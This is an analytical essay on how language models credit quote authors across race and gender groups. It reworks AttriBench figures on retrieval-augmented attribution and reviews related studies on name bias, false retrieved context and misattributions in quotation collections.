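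In GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick the gap widened, and a simple model explains why. Let k be the share of a group's quotes whose author a model is able to name, and let s be the share of those for which it actually gives the name when the prompt asks only for context. Then

share of right names = k · s

Without pairs, k is tiny in GPT-OSS-120B, so k × s is also tiny and a large difference in s can't show. With pairs, k is about 0.99 for everyone, so the difference in s is visible. Accuracy with pairs and the author reminder is a reasonable estimate of k. Dividing by it gives an s of 84.7 ÷ 98.8 = 0.86 for White men and 73.6 ÷ 99.0 = 0.74 for Black women.

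If s was the same before retrieval, the results of the direct prompt give an estimate of what GPT-OSS-120B did without pairs:

White men: 2.7% × 0.86 = 2.3%

Black women: 1.6% × 0.74 = 1.2%

Under this assumption, the gap would have grown from about 1 point to 11.1 points. Without it, the earlier gap could still hardly have been larger than 3 points, because the model named the right author for only 2.7% of quotes by White men when asked directly.

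For Llama-4 Maverick under the indirect prompt, the same calculation predicts that the model credited White men with 10.0% of their quotes without pairs, close to the measured 9.8%. It predicts 5.0% for Black women, so the gap roughly doubled, from about 5 points without pairs to 10.5 with them.

The Multirace set adds a third clear case. With the reminder but no pairs, Qwen3-Next-80B named the right author for only 5.9% of quotes by White authors. Models generally did worse without the reminder, so White authors' lead with neither reminder nor pairs must have been less than 5.9 points. With pairs, they lead Latino authors by 7.4 points and Asian authors by 9.5. In GPT-OSS-120B, White authors' lead over Latino authors grew from at most about 3 points without pairs to 16 points with them.

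The gap grew in models that have poor recall, tend to leave names out, and leave out some groups' names more than others'. Poor recall alone is not enough to widen it. Qwen3.5-397B recalls slightly fewer authors than Llama-4 Maverick, but it gives nearly every name that it finds in the prompt.

Every group still gained a lot. With the pairs, GPT-OSS-120B credited Black women for 73.6% of their quotes, up from almost none. The result fails Dehghan and McDonald's standards of equal accuracy and equal improvement. Removing the pairs would make the gap smaller again, but nearly everyone would lose credit for their quotes. It would be better to get the model to mention the names it already has.

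### Reading a name and mentioning it

The author reminder does exactly that. The table gives White men's lead over Black women in right names, in percentage points, with a minus sign where Black women are ahead:

| Model | Reminder, no pairs | Pairs, no reminder | Reminder and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.3 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.3 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
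| GLM-5 | 8.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.1 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8 | 11.1 | −0.2 |

The reminder without pairs does not narrow the gap in recall. In the three models with the best recall, it widens the gap by about a point compared with the plain indirect prompt, since the models now give more of the names they have memorized, which include more White men. Pairs without the reminder close the gap in some models and open it in others, and only the reminder and pairs together close it in every model.

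This is strong evidence that the remaining gap isn't caused by difficulty reading the examples. The search returns the same five pairs with or without the reminder, so GPT-OSS-120B had the same names in its prompt both times. Adding the five-word reminder raised its rate of correct names from 84.7% to 98.8% for White men and from 73.6% to 99.0% for Black women. If the model had trouble finding or copying Black women's names from the examples, that trouble would have remained.

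The comparison also indicates that the scoring patterns did not often miss Black women's names, since they found 99% of them under the reminder. A model might use shorter forms of a name in one kind of answer than in the other, but that could hardly account for 11 points.

The answers can't show how the model comes to omit a name. It may use the true pair to work out the quote's context and then write a sentence that doesn't mention the author. Or it may write about the quote alone and ignore the examples until the word "author" in the prompt makes them relevant. These possibilities call for different remedies, and checking the answers that name nobody is one way to tell them apart. If those answers contain facts that fit the author, such as the right decade or country, more often than answers generated without the pairs, the model was using the name without giving it.

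The paper also doesn't separate the failures with evidence into missing names and wrong names. Most are probably missing names, because the models almost never chose a wrong name when the prompt asked for the author. But the four neighbouring pairs contain up to four other names that a summary could credit by mistake, which would harm the author more than crediting nobody.

Berman and colleagues count a missing name as a failure under the direct prompt, but under the indirect prompt they ask only whether omissions follow race and gender. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3.1's results on the Intersectional set are acceptable, because it omits about 17% of names in every group. Those omissions may be a matter of style in a one-sentence answer. GPT-OSS-120B's results, however, need an explanation regardless of what the right omission rate is.

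The omissions don't seem to rest on a firm judgement about relevance, which could have explained the gap if more of the authors irrelevant to the context happened to be Black women. With the reminder, the model had to name the author only "if relevant", so if it had judged a quarter of these authors irrelevant, it could have kept leaving them out, but it named 99% of them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may treat any mention of the author as a request for the name.

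Retrieved pairs may also act as a reminder to name the author. Without pairs, GPT-5.1 correctly named White men under the indirect prompt at 54% of its rate under the direct one. With pairs, it named them for 96.4% of their quotes under the indirect prompt. The pairs therefore supplied names that the model lacked and also made it much more likely to mention the names it could give, perhaps because a list of quotes with authors suggests that authorship matters. In Llama-4 Maverick, the indirect rate as a share of the direct rate hardly changed, from 84% to about 86%. A run with four neighbours and no true pair would separate the two effects, since it would keep the list of authors but leave out the answer.

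Models may also be more likely to name authors they already associate with the quote. This fits the Multirace set, where Latino and Asian authors had the lowest average recall and the highest suppression with evidence. It fits the Intersectional set less well. Models recalled Black men and Black women equally often on average, but nine of the eleven left Black women uncredited more often than Black men when the name was in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B recalled White women least, at 0.8%, but left out Black women most often.

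The remaining possible causes are the quotes and the names. AttriBench doesn't balance the groups by genre, and some quotes are harder to explain without naming the author. It is hard to give the context of a line from a novel without mentioning who wrote the novel, but a saying about courage can be explained without its author. If Black women's quotes in the set include more sayings of that kind, a model could leave out their names more often without responding to race or gender. Alternatively, the model may be responding to the name itself, and would credit the same quote more often if the prompt listed it under a White man's name. AttriBench can't distinguish these explanations because each quote appears with only one author.

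## Whether the author's name itself changes who is credited

AttriBench can't show whether the gap that remains with retrieved pairs comes from the names or the quotes, but Berman and colleagues checked one way the quotes might differ. They searched Google for the full text of 3,188 quotes from the Intersectional set, each together with its author's name. The typical search returned about 46 results for Black women and 45 for White men, so the two groups' quotes probably appeared beside their authors' names about equally often in the models' training data. The quotes could still differ in genre or subject.

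Researchers can test the effect of an author's name directly by keeping the text the same and changing only the name. They have done this with web documents, scientific references and news articles, but apparently not with quotes. They found that a label can change who gets credit, but the effects of male, female or foreign names were mostly smaller than the largest gaps in AttriBench.

### Human and AI labels on the same documents

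Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave three models a question and ten retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer the question and cite their sources by number. A label on each document gave its author as a human or a language model. In one version of the test, people had written all ten documents and only the labels changed. These are the results for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

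| Model | Right document cited when labelled human, others AI | Right document cited when labelled AI, others human | Difference in points | Difference in correct answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 71.8% | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 69.6% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0% | 70.6% | 3.4 | −1.0 |

All three models cited the right document more often when its label said a human wrote it. This also happened when Llama 3 had rewritten all ten documents, so the preference followed the label rather than the style. The paper reports an overall change of 3 to 18% in attribution quality, which covers both how often a model cites the right document and what share of its citations go to that document. Those figures match the smallest and largest differences between opposite labellings, 3.3 and 18.2 percentage points.

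The label mattered mainly when documents in the same prompt had different labels. When all ten documents had the same label, Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Llama 3 cited the right document for 71.0% of questions when every label was human, 69.2% when every label was AI, and 72.0% with no labels.

The prompt also drew attention to the labels by stating that humans had written some documents and a language model had written the others. A model could reasonably treat that as a hint about reliability, but a woman's or a man's name gives no such hint. The experiment therefore shows that author labels can change which sources a model credits, but it doesn't test demographic bias.

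In a further version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the "human" label with names drawn at random from a list of 100 male and female names. The models still favoured documents with a human author, though the difference was smaller in 20 of 24 comparisons. Because the names were assigned at random, the same answers could be used to test whether the models cited men more often than women, but the paper leaves gender and race to future work.

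### Male and female names on the same references

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested the effect of gender. Four models read the title and abstract of a scientific paper and a list of 20, 30 or 48 works it cites, then chose the ten most relevant. The test covered 660 papers from 22 fields. The study replaced each work's real authors with a team of invented men or invented women, and rotated the teams so that every work appeared under both. For example, when five of the 20 works in a list had women's names, four versions of the list gave each work women's names once and men's names three times.

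If m is the rate at which a model chose works under men's names and f the rate under women's, He's measure of bias is

(m − f) / (m + f)

A value of 0.031 means that m is 1.031 ÷ 0.969 = 1.064 times f, so the model chose works 6.4% more often under men's names. Converted in this way, He's averages across all fields are:

| Model | Lists with mostly men | Lists with mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6.4% | +4.1% |
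| GPT-4o-mini | +2.2% | +2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | +4.1% | −4.1% |
| Claude Haiku | +3.3% | −5.8% |

GPT-4o favoured men both in lists of mostly men and in lists of mostly women, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was more common. No model had a significant preference in lists with equal numbers of men and women. This is surprising for GPT-4o, because a fixed preference for men's names should appear in these lists too. Its preference must depend partly on the other names in the prompt.

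The effects are small in percentage points. A model that chooses ten of 30 works chooses a third of them on average, so a 6.4% advantage means roughly 34% against 32%. In AttriBench, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick left White women uncredited about five percentage points more often than White men.

Majority preference could matter more in a working quote system than it did with AttriBench's balanced collection, because searching an ordinary collection would usually return lists with a White and male majority.

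He also tried an instruction not to favour men or the majority and not to guess gender from names. It reduced the bias only modestly, and in lists of mostly women it strengthened the preference for the majority. Removing the names would be more reliable for references, but it wouldn't work for quote attribution, where the model has to name the author.

Authors' names affect which papers language models cite much less than the papers' content does. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models choose up to ten papers to cite from lists of 30, which paired real abstracts with invented authors. Some papers were cited far more often than others, and in GPT-5 mini the papers' content explained about 90% of this variation.

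That still leaves room for a gap between groups. Suppose papers' citation rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. A three-point gap between two equal-sized groups contributes a variance of only 1.5² = 2.25, about 0.6% of the total. A preference as large as GPT-4o's would therefore fit easily within the remaining 10%.

### Surnames and factual errors

A much larger experiment found that authors' names had almost no effect on how often models' answers contained factual errors. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that each combine a true or false claim with a real or invented citation. For the invented citations, they drew surnames from lists of popular names by country.

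Three small models answered the full set, and their error rates differed by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points between the highest and lowest of seven world regions. Chance alone would produce a spread of about one point if the regions were equally common and the error rate was 30%, so the surnames can explain little of the difference.

The other four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered only 15,000 prompts each. By the same calculation, chance would produce a spread of nearly four points in those models. Khurana and colleagues reasonably treat their wider spreads as noise, but an effect as large as the one in GPT-4o could also go undetected in a sample of that size.

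Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points, depending on the model. Neither the prestige of the journal nor the region of the surname made a consistent difference.

Surnames are a weak signal of the groups in AttriBench, however. "Johnson et al." doesn't show the author's gender, and Black and White Americans share many surnames, so the result is more relevant to AttriBench's gaps for Asian and Latino authors than to the gap between White men and Black women. A stronger signal may have more effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models judged identical statements, and all four agreed with them less when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than to "a person".

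### Being right and giving credit

The results also differ because the experiments measured different things. A model can answer correctly and still cite the wrong document or leave out the author, so credit can shift while accuracy stays the same. In the experiment by Abolghasemi and colleagues, swapping the labels changed how often models cited the right document by 3.4 to 8.0 points, but changed the share of correct answers by at most 2.4 points. AuthorityBench measured only errors, so it would have missed a change in who got credit.

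Choosing references also makes authors compete for a limited number of places. When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten citations in pilot runs, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and favouritism was no longer measurable. An AuthorityBench prompt contains only one citation, so it involves no such competition.

AttriBench's indirect prompt falls between these cases. The model doesn't have to choose one author over another, but it can write only one sentence, so naming the author leaves less room for the date, the book and other context. Some of the gap might disappear if the model could write a paragraph.

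Models don't always favour men when sources conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting versions of a fact about a fictional person, place or thing, each with its own source. Most models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals. Between two named individuals, gender had only a weak effect, and most models slightly favoured the woman's version.

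The closest precedent for the indirect prompt is a test of news summaries. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, took 683 news articles and made 20 versions of each, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in every version were men and half were women. Their measure is the odds that a summary includes a person from one group, divided by the odds for the other group, minus 1. It is 0 for a model that is equally likely to include people from either group.

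All seven summarisers scored between 0 and 0.04, and the results for race were similar. On the same scale, AttriBench's gap between White men and White women is 0.40 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.47 in Llama-4 Maverick. This is the best evidence that names alone don't explain AttriBench's gaps, but it isn't decisive. The summarisers were older models, and leaving out a quote's author is easier than summarising a news story without the people in it.

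In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1. They combined the results with a measure of invented people in the summaries, which Steen and Markert had found to be biased, and published only the combined score, which can't show whether newer models leave out women more often.

A particular person's name can affect a model's output even where gender doesn't. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), researchers replaced one president with another in the same article. Summarisers that wrote their own sentences mentioned Donald Trump less often than the other presidents.

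### Swapping the name on a quote

An experiment could settle this for quotes by repeating AttriBench's indirect prompt with retrieved pairs and changing only the name in the true pair. The dataset already matches each Black woman with a White man of similar fame. Both her quote and his would appear once under her name and once under his. The experiment would measure whether the model's answer contains the name listed in the retrieved pair, regardless of who wrote the quote.

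This gives four rates. Let the capital letter stand for the quote and the small letter for the name, so that Wb is the rate for White men's quotes under Black women's names. The gap then splits into two parts:

name effect = ½ [(Ww − Wb) + (Bw − Bb)]

quote effect = ½ [(Ww − Bw) + (Wb − Bb)]

The two parts add up to Ww − Bb, the gap that AttriBench measured. For GPT-OSS-120B, Ww is 84.7% and Bb is 73.6%, a gap of 11.1 points. The other two rates are unknown, and the table uses invented values to show two possible results:

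| Possible result | Ww | Wb | Bw | Bb | Name effect | Quote effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model responds mostly to the quotes | 84.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 0.7 | 10.4 |
| The model responds mostly to the names | 84.7 | 75.0 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

The Intersectional set has 1,991 quotes per group, enough to measure the name effect to within a few points and to tell these results apart.

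If a model has memorized who wrote a quote, swapping the author's name might not change its answer. This would rarely happen with GPT-OSS-120B, which named fewer than 3% of authors from memory, but it could distort the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test would also have to leave out quotes that reveal the speaker's race or gender, since a sentence that begins "As a Black woman" would contradict a White man's name.

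Real names also carry reputations, as the Trump result suggests. A second run with invented names would separate the effect of a group from the effect of a person, but those names would need careful matching. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill blanks in sentences with one of two first names. They found that the choice depended on a name's popularity and typical age as well as on gender and race. The models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, and their preferences varied greatly from sentence to sentence. Each group would therefore need many names, spread over many quotes.

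The four neighbours should stay the same in the main run, because the effects that He and Abolghasemi and colleagues found depended on the other labels in the prompt. A further run could change the neighbours' names, for example to all White men or all Black women. Adding the author reminder would check whether the models can read and copy the swapped names.

Evidence from other tasks suggests the name effect would be well below 11 points. Gendered names changed GPT-4o's choice of references by two or three points and the contents of news summaries by about one point at most. If that holds for quotes, most of the gap comes from the content of the quotes or from models' associations with particular authors. But none of these experiments used GPT-OSS-120B or Llama-4 Maverick, the models with the largest gaps, and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

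No study published by early December 2026 appears to have made this swap. It would be easy to do, since Berman and colleagues have released their code and data, and anyone can download both of those models.

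## When the retrieved pair carries the wrong author

Published collections credit some quotes to people who never wrote them, so a search can find the exact quote but return the wrong author. In AttriBench, models given the true quote-author pair nearly always repeated the name in it when asked for the author. A model that can't attribute a quote from memory can't tell a false pair from a true one. GPT-OSS-120B recalled fewer than 3% of authors, so it would probably have repeated most wrong names just as readily.

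### The copying effect

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, described this behaviour in two early models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and called it the copying effect. In a sentiment classification task, the models read a few product reviews, each labelled "great" or "terrible", and then chose a label for a new review. In one test, the examples included the new review itself. GPT-J repeated that example's label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for GPT-NeoX were 94.2% and 81.7%.

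Some of these matches are coincidences, because there were only two labels. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J misclassified about 27% of reviews from the same dataset, and those answers would have matched a wrong label anyway. But the wrong example raised the error rate to 74%, while the correct one lowered it to 9%. Coincidence matters much less with authors, since a model is unlikely to give the same wrong name as the prompt by chance.

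Wrong labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random. Over six datasets, GPT-J averaged 67.9% with correctly labelled examples and 67.4% with randomly labelled ones. Random examples mainly show a model the task's format, a review followed by one of two words. An example that closely resembles the input also gives the model an answer to copy. When Lyu and colleagues put random labels on the sentences most similar to each review, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 62.1%, below the 73.2% it reached with no examples. With random labels on unrelated sentences, its accuracy was 77.8%.

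Nearest-neighbour search makes it more important that the examples name the right author, because it selects the examples a model is most likely to copy. Lyu and colleagues reduced copying by replacing labels with synonyms, but this method can't be used for author names because they have no synonyms.

### Memory against the prompt

Newer models recall more, and they can use what they recall to reject a false name. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested whether they do so more often for well-known subjects. Five models answered 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each prompt included a sentence with a false answer. The table gives the percentage of false answers that each model adopted, first for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and then for the third with the most:

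| Model | False sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 76.5 → 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 55.9 → 27.3 |

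When models saw only the false sentence and the question, an author's fame did almost nothing to keep them from being misled, except in Llama 4 Maverick. Fame made a clear difference in four models when they had first answered the question without the false sentence. The last column also shows a difference, but it covers only 33 or 34 questions per group, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop from 11.8% to zero represents just four answers.

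Page views measure how well known a subject is, which is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested this knowledge directly by asking each model about news events without a passage. They then asked again with a passage that supported a false answer. The next table shows how often, in percent, the models adopted the false answer, first on questions they had answered correctly without a passage and then on the rest. The checking prompt's rates are the neutral prompt's rates plus the reported changes.

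| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt to check the passage | Warning that the passage may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9, 53.8 | 82.3, 94.9 | 13.8, 44.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1, 76.4 | 70.4, 90.3 | 12.9, 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2, 91.6 | 79.6, 91.9 | 29.8, 68.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0, 92.8 | 82.3, 91.9 | 47.8, 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1, 94.0 | 89.0, 95.5 | 53.5, 84.5 |

Every model resisted incorrect passages more when its own knowledge included the correct answer. The neutral prompt encouraged this by describing the passage as possibly incorrect and requesting the answer the model believed. The checking prompt did harm because it also made the passage the primary source. It lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy even with true passages, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. The warning gave priority to the model's own knowledge and changed accuracy with true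 passages by less than a percentage point in all five models.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gave two smaller models false facts from a database on questions they could answer alone. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then answered 8.2% of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. When the models first wrote down what they knew, and a small trained program rated how reliable each note was, these figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. Llama-3.1-8B answered about a fifth of these questions wrongly and left most of the others unanswered, so a retrieved pair with the wrong author could also lead a model to name nobody.

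Models resist false context more when they know the subject well, but mainly when something in the prompt gets them to use their own knowledge. AttriBench's prompt lists the pairs under "Retrieved examples" and doesn't mention that they could be wrong. That is closer to Jeripity Venkata's bare sentence than to Lai and Huang's neutral prompt, and the similarity score of 1.0 beside the name might make a false pair more convincing. A model's knowledge of a famous author would therefore probably do little to help it resist a false pair.

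Earlier research also linked familiarity to resistance. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a subject's susceptibility as

susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

Susceptibility is the difference between H(A), the model's uncertainty about the answer without any context, and H(A | C), its average uncertainty after it reads one. High susceptibility means that the answer depends heavily on what the prompt contains. In the model studied most closely, familiar subjects had lower susceptibility. Susceptibility also differed between stereotypically masculine and feminine names, but this was found only in a small test with gender-biased contexts.

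*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that another indicator was a better predictor than popularity. Jeripity Venkata describes that indicator as how likely the fact is to change. But who wrote a quote doesn't change, and on mostly stable facts Jeripity Venkata found that page views predicted resistance while the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not.

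In *Task Matters* (2025), models that had to answer from their own knowledge did better when the false text was less plausible. Some of the false answers that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, such as the claim that the American senator Rand Paul was the son of an Assyrian king. Wrong credits in quotation collections are seldom so easy to spot, since Maya Angelou, for example, could well have written Hurston's sentence about the untold story.

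### A famous author and an obscure one

GPT-5.1's rates under the neutral prompt give a rough idea of what is at stake for different authors. Suppose that the model can name a famous author for 60% of her quotes and an obscure author for 5% of hers, and that it is right 98% of the time with a correct pair. If r is the share of quotes it can attribute from memory, a false pair leads it to give the false name at the rate

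r × 0.331 + (1 − r) × 0.764

At best, the model still names the right author when it knows the quote and rejects the false name, which happens for a share r × 0.669 of the quotes.

| | Famous author | Obscure author |
|---|---|---|
| Right name, no pair | 60% | 5% |
| Right name, correct pair | 98% | 98% |
| Right name, false pair | 40.1% | 3.3% |
| False name from the pair | 50.4% | 74.2% |

A correct pair raises accuracy by 93 points for the obscure author and 38 for the famous one. Compared with having no pair, a false pair lowers accuracy by 20 points for the famous author but by less than two for the obscure author, because the model credited her with almost none of her quotes to begin with. The false pair does, however, put one particular wrong name on most of her quotes, where the model might otherwise have said that it didn't know.

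Compared with a correct pair, however, a pair with the wrong author lowers correct attribution by 95 points for the obscure author and 58 for the famous one. Whether the obscure author gets credit depends almost entirely on the collection being right, while the model can still credit the famous author from what it learned in training.

The famous author loses this advantage under a prompt like Jeripity Venkata's bare sentence. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted at least 98.7% of false answers in both the most viewed and the least viewed thirds. If it did the same with quotes, the famous author's accuracy would fall from 60% to about 1%.

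AttriBench's groups differ much less than these two authors do. If r is GPT-5.1's accuracy without pairs (34.0% for White men and 24.8% for Black women), the formula predicts that the model would adopt 61.7% of false names on White men's quotes and 65.7% on Black women's. This four-point difference is modest, and the prediction assumes that models treat a name beside a quote as they treat a passage of news. If false pairs do widen the gap between groups, the more likely reason is that one group's quotes are miscredited more often in collections.

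### Wrong credits in published collections

Many women's lines are credited to men. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, lists some of the best known in his Yale Alumni Magazine article *Anonymous was a woman*, and argues that more famous men now get credit for the wit of many forgotten women. For example, Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ..." to describe Voltaire's attitude in her own words, in a 1906 book about him that she published under the name S. G. Tallentyre. Shapiro notes that Bartlett's, the best-known American quotation book, lists the line under Voltaire and cites a letter that doesn't contain it.

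Shapiro also found little evidence of research into where the quotations in Bartlett's came from. The first edition, from 1855, closely followed an earlier English handbook, which Yale Alumni Magazine traces to Isabella Rushton Preston. A collection that borrows from another can inherit its errors, and websites spread them further. A survey on Sue Brewton's blog covered 110 sites that carried one misquote and found that 39% were mainly or largely quotation sites. That is only one misquote, but such sites are an obvious source for anyone building a collection to search.

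The 2021 edition of Shapiro's book adds more cases. A Way with Words' *New Yale Book of Quotations* mentions "Iron Curtain", which the political reformer Ethel Snowden used before Winston Churchill. A review by the radio station WSHU (2021) gives the rule "the bigger the name, the more likely the misattribution." Famous women can also get credit for other people's words. MEL Magazine's *I really didn’t say everything I said* describes how Marilyn Monroe came to be credited with the historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich's line about women who misbehave.

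None of this evidence gives a rate of misattribution. Shapiro (2019) asked members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list for famous quotations "usually attributed to a man" but originated by a woman. A list compiled that way can only contain errors that credit men with women's words, and it has no count of correctly credited quotes for comparison. Shapiro later wrote that the new edition had a "significant number" of such cases, but didn't say what share of the book they make up.

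The measured error rates are low, but they aren't broken down by group. For *QUILL* (2024), a collection built from published books and reputable websites, three people checked 100 English quotes with search engines and found 99 genuine and correctly credited. In two Chinese parts, 97 and 98 out of 100 passed. This kind of check can miss the most widespread errors, since a search for a popular misattribution returns many pages that repeat it. Berman and colleagues checked 200 of AttriBench's quotes and found two wrong credits.

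That 1% applies to the collection after Berman and colleagues had dropped quotes listed under several authors, which are among the most doubtful. AttriBench therefore can't show what a model does when two retrieved pairs give different names for the same quote.

There appear to be no published figures on how often collections miscredit quotes by women compared with men, or by Black authors compared with White authors. A difference between groups in this error rate could determine whether retrieval narrows the gap. In the earlier example of the famous and the obscure author, suppose every quote has a pair. If 1% of the pairs name the wrong author for both, their accuracy differs by 0.4 points. If 2% do for the famous author and 10% for the obscure one, it differs by 8.3 points.

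Checking quotes listed under women's names isn't enough to measure these rates, because it can reveal lines that women didn't write but not women's lines listed under men. *QuoteKG* (2022), a multilingual quote collection, has the same limitation because it marks some quotes as misattributed, including several listed under Albert Einstein, but files them under the person wrongly credited. A better method would start from books and speeches by authors in each group, pick out lines that circulate as quotations, and look up whose name the collections give. Telling a 1% error rate from a 3% one would take about 770 quotes per group. Full-text search makes this method feasible. Oxford University Press describes a researcher who paged through Thomas Jefferson's writings in the early 1990s without finding a line that an online search later located at once.

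### When memory has the same error

A model may have learned the misattribution from the same websites. If it learned to attribute "I disapprove of what you say" to Voltaire, a false pair matches its training, and a pair that credits Hall conflicts with it. Lai and Huang's warning would then preserve the error, since it makes a model favor what it learned in training over the prompt. Their good results with true passages don't rule this out, because a model can answer most questions correctly and still give wrong answers about famous misattributions with high confidence.

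Pham Van and Tran show the general drawback of relying on memory. They scored each method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the context was right. Two methods that put memory first scored only 40 and 1, though they did much better when the context was false. The best approach therefore depends on how often the context is right. If about 99% of a collection's credits are correct, following the retrieved pair is the better rule for most quotes, and it credits Hall wherever the collection has corrected the error.

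Models may be no more likely to choose a wrong name when it is famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and they made fewer mistakes when the wrong one was more famous. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The models' mistakes came from associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution. Voltaire's strong association with free speech could mislead a model in the same way, whether or not he is more famous than Hall. To test this directly, researchers could give models pairs with the corrected author for Shapiro's cases and count how often they still name the man.

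## When the quote is not among the retrieved pairs

A nearest-neighbour search always returns its top five pairs, even if none contains the quote. The prompt then lists up to five authors, usually all wrong. This never happened in AttriBench, because its collection held every quote. It would be common in a working system, and its effect on the gap between groups would depend on whose names the search returns and what the model does with them.

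### Names that come up too often

Some authors appear among the nearest neighbours far more often than others. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, measured this in systems that guess who wrote an anonymous text. Such a system embeds the anonymous text and each candidate's known writing, then ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the text. If police treat the top ten as suspects, an author who often appears there for other people's texts will repeatedly come under suspicion.

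Their Misattribution Unfairness Index compares how often each author appears in the top k with how often a random ranking would put them there. For H candidate authors and Q anonymous texts, the expected number of appearances is

E = k × Q ÷ H, rounded up

If c is the number of times that an author actually appears in the top k, then

index = sum over all authors of max(0, c − E) ÷ [k × (Q − E)]

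The sum includes only appearances beyond the expected number, so authors who appear less often than expected add nothing to it. Dividing it by its largest possible value, reached when the same k authors top every ranking, gives an index from 0, the fairest result, to 1.

In an invented case with ten authors, ten texts and a k of 2, there are 20 places to fill, so the expected number of appearances per author, E, is 2. If the authors appear 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 times, two of them exceed E, by 4 and 2, and the index is 6 ÷ (2 × 8) = 0.375. If the same two authors took all 20 places, the index would be 16 ÷ 16 = 1.

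The largest test used posts from Reddit, with 111,396 candidate authors and 25,000 query authors. These are the results for five embedding models:

| Model | Index at k = 10 | Appearances of the most over-represented author, relative to the expected number | Right author in the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.31 | 39 times | 15% |
| MPNet, retrained for authorship | 0.17 | 12.25 times | 40% |
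| StyleDist. | 0.15 | 8.25 times | 9% |
| LUAR | 0.12 | 9.75 times | 82% |
| Wegmann | 0.09 | 4.5 times | 8% |

SBERT is a general-purpose model of meaning, while Wegmann represents style. With SBERT, 1,599 authors appeared more than five times as often as expected, compared with three for Wegmann. Accuracy and fairness had no clear relationship. Wegmann was the fairest model but the worst at finding the right author, while LUAR was by far the most accurate and the second fairest.

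A random ranking would score above 0, because some authors would exceed the expected number by luck. On Reddit, the expected number is about 2.2. The formula rounds this up to 3, but the published ratios are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that the researchers used 4. Luck alone would give an index of about 0.14 if the expected number is 3, or 0.05 if it is 4. Much of Wegmann's 0.09 could therefore be luck, but SBERT's 0.31 is well above both figures.

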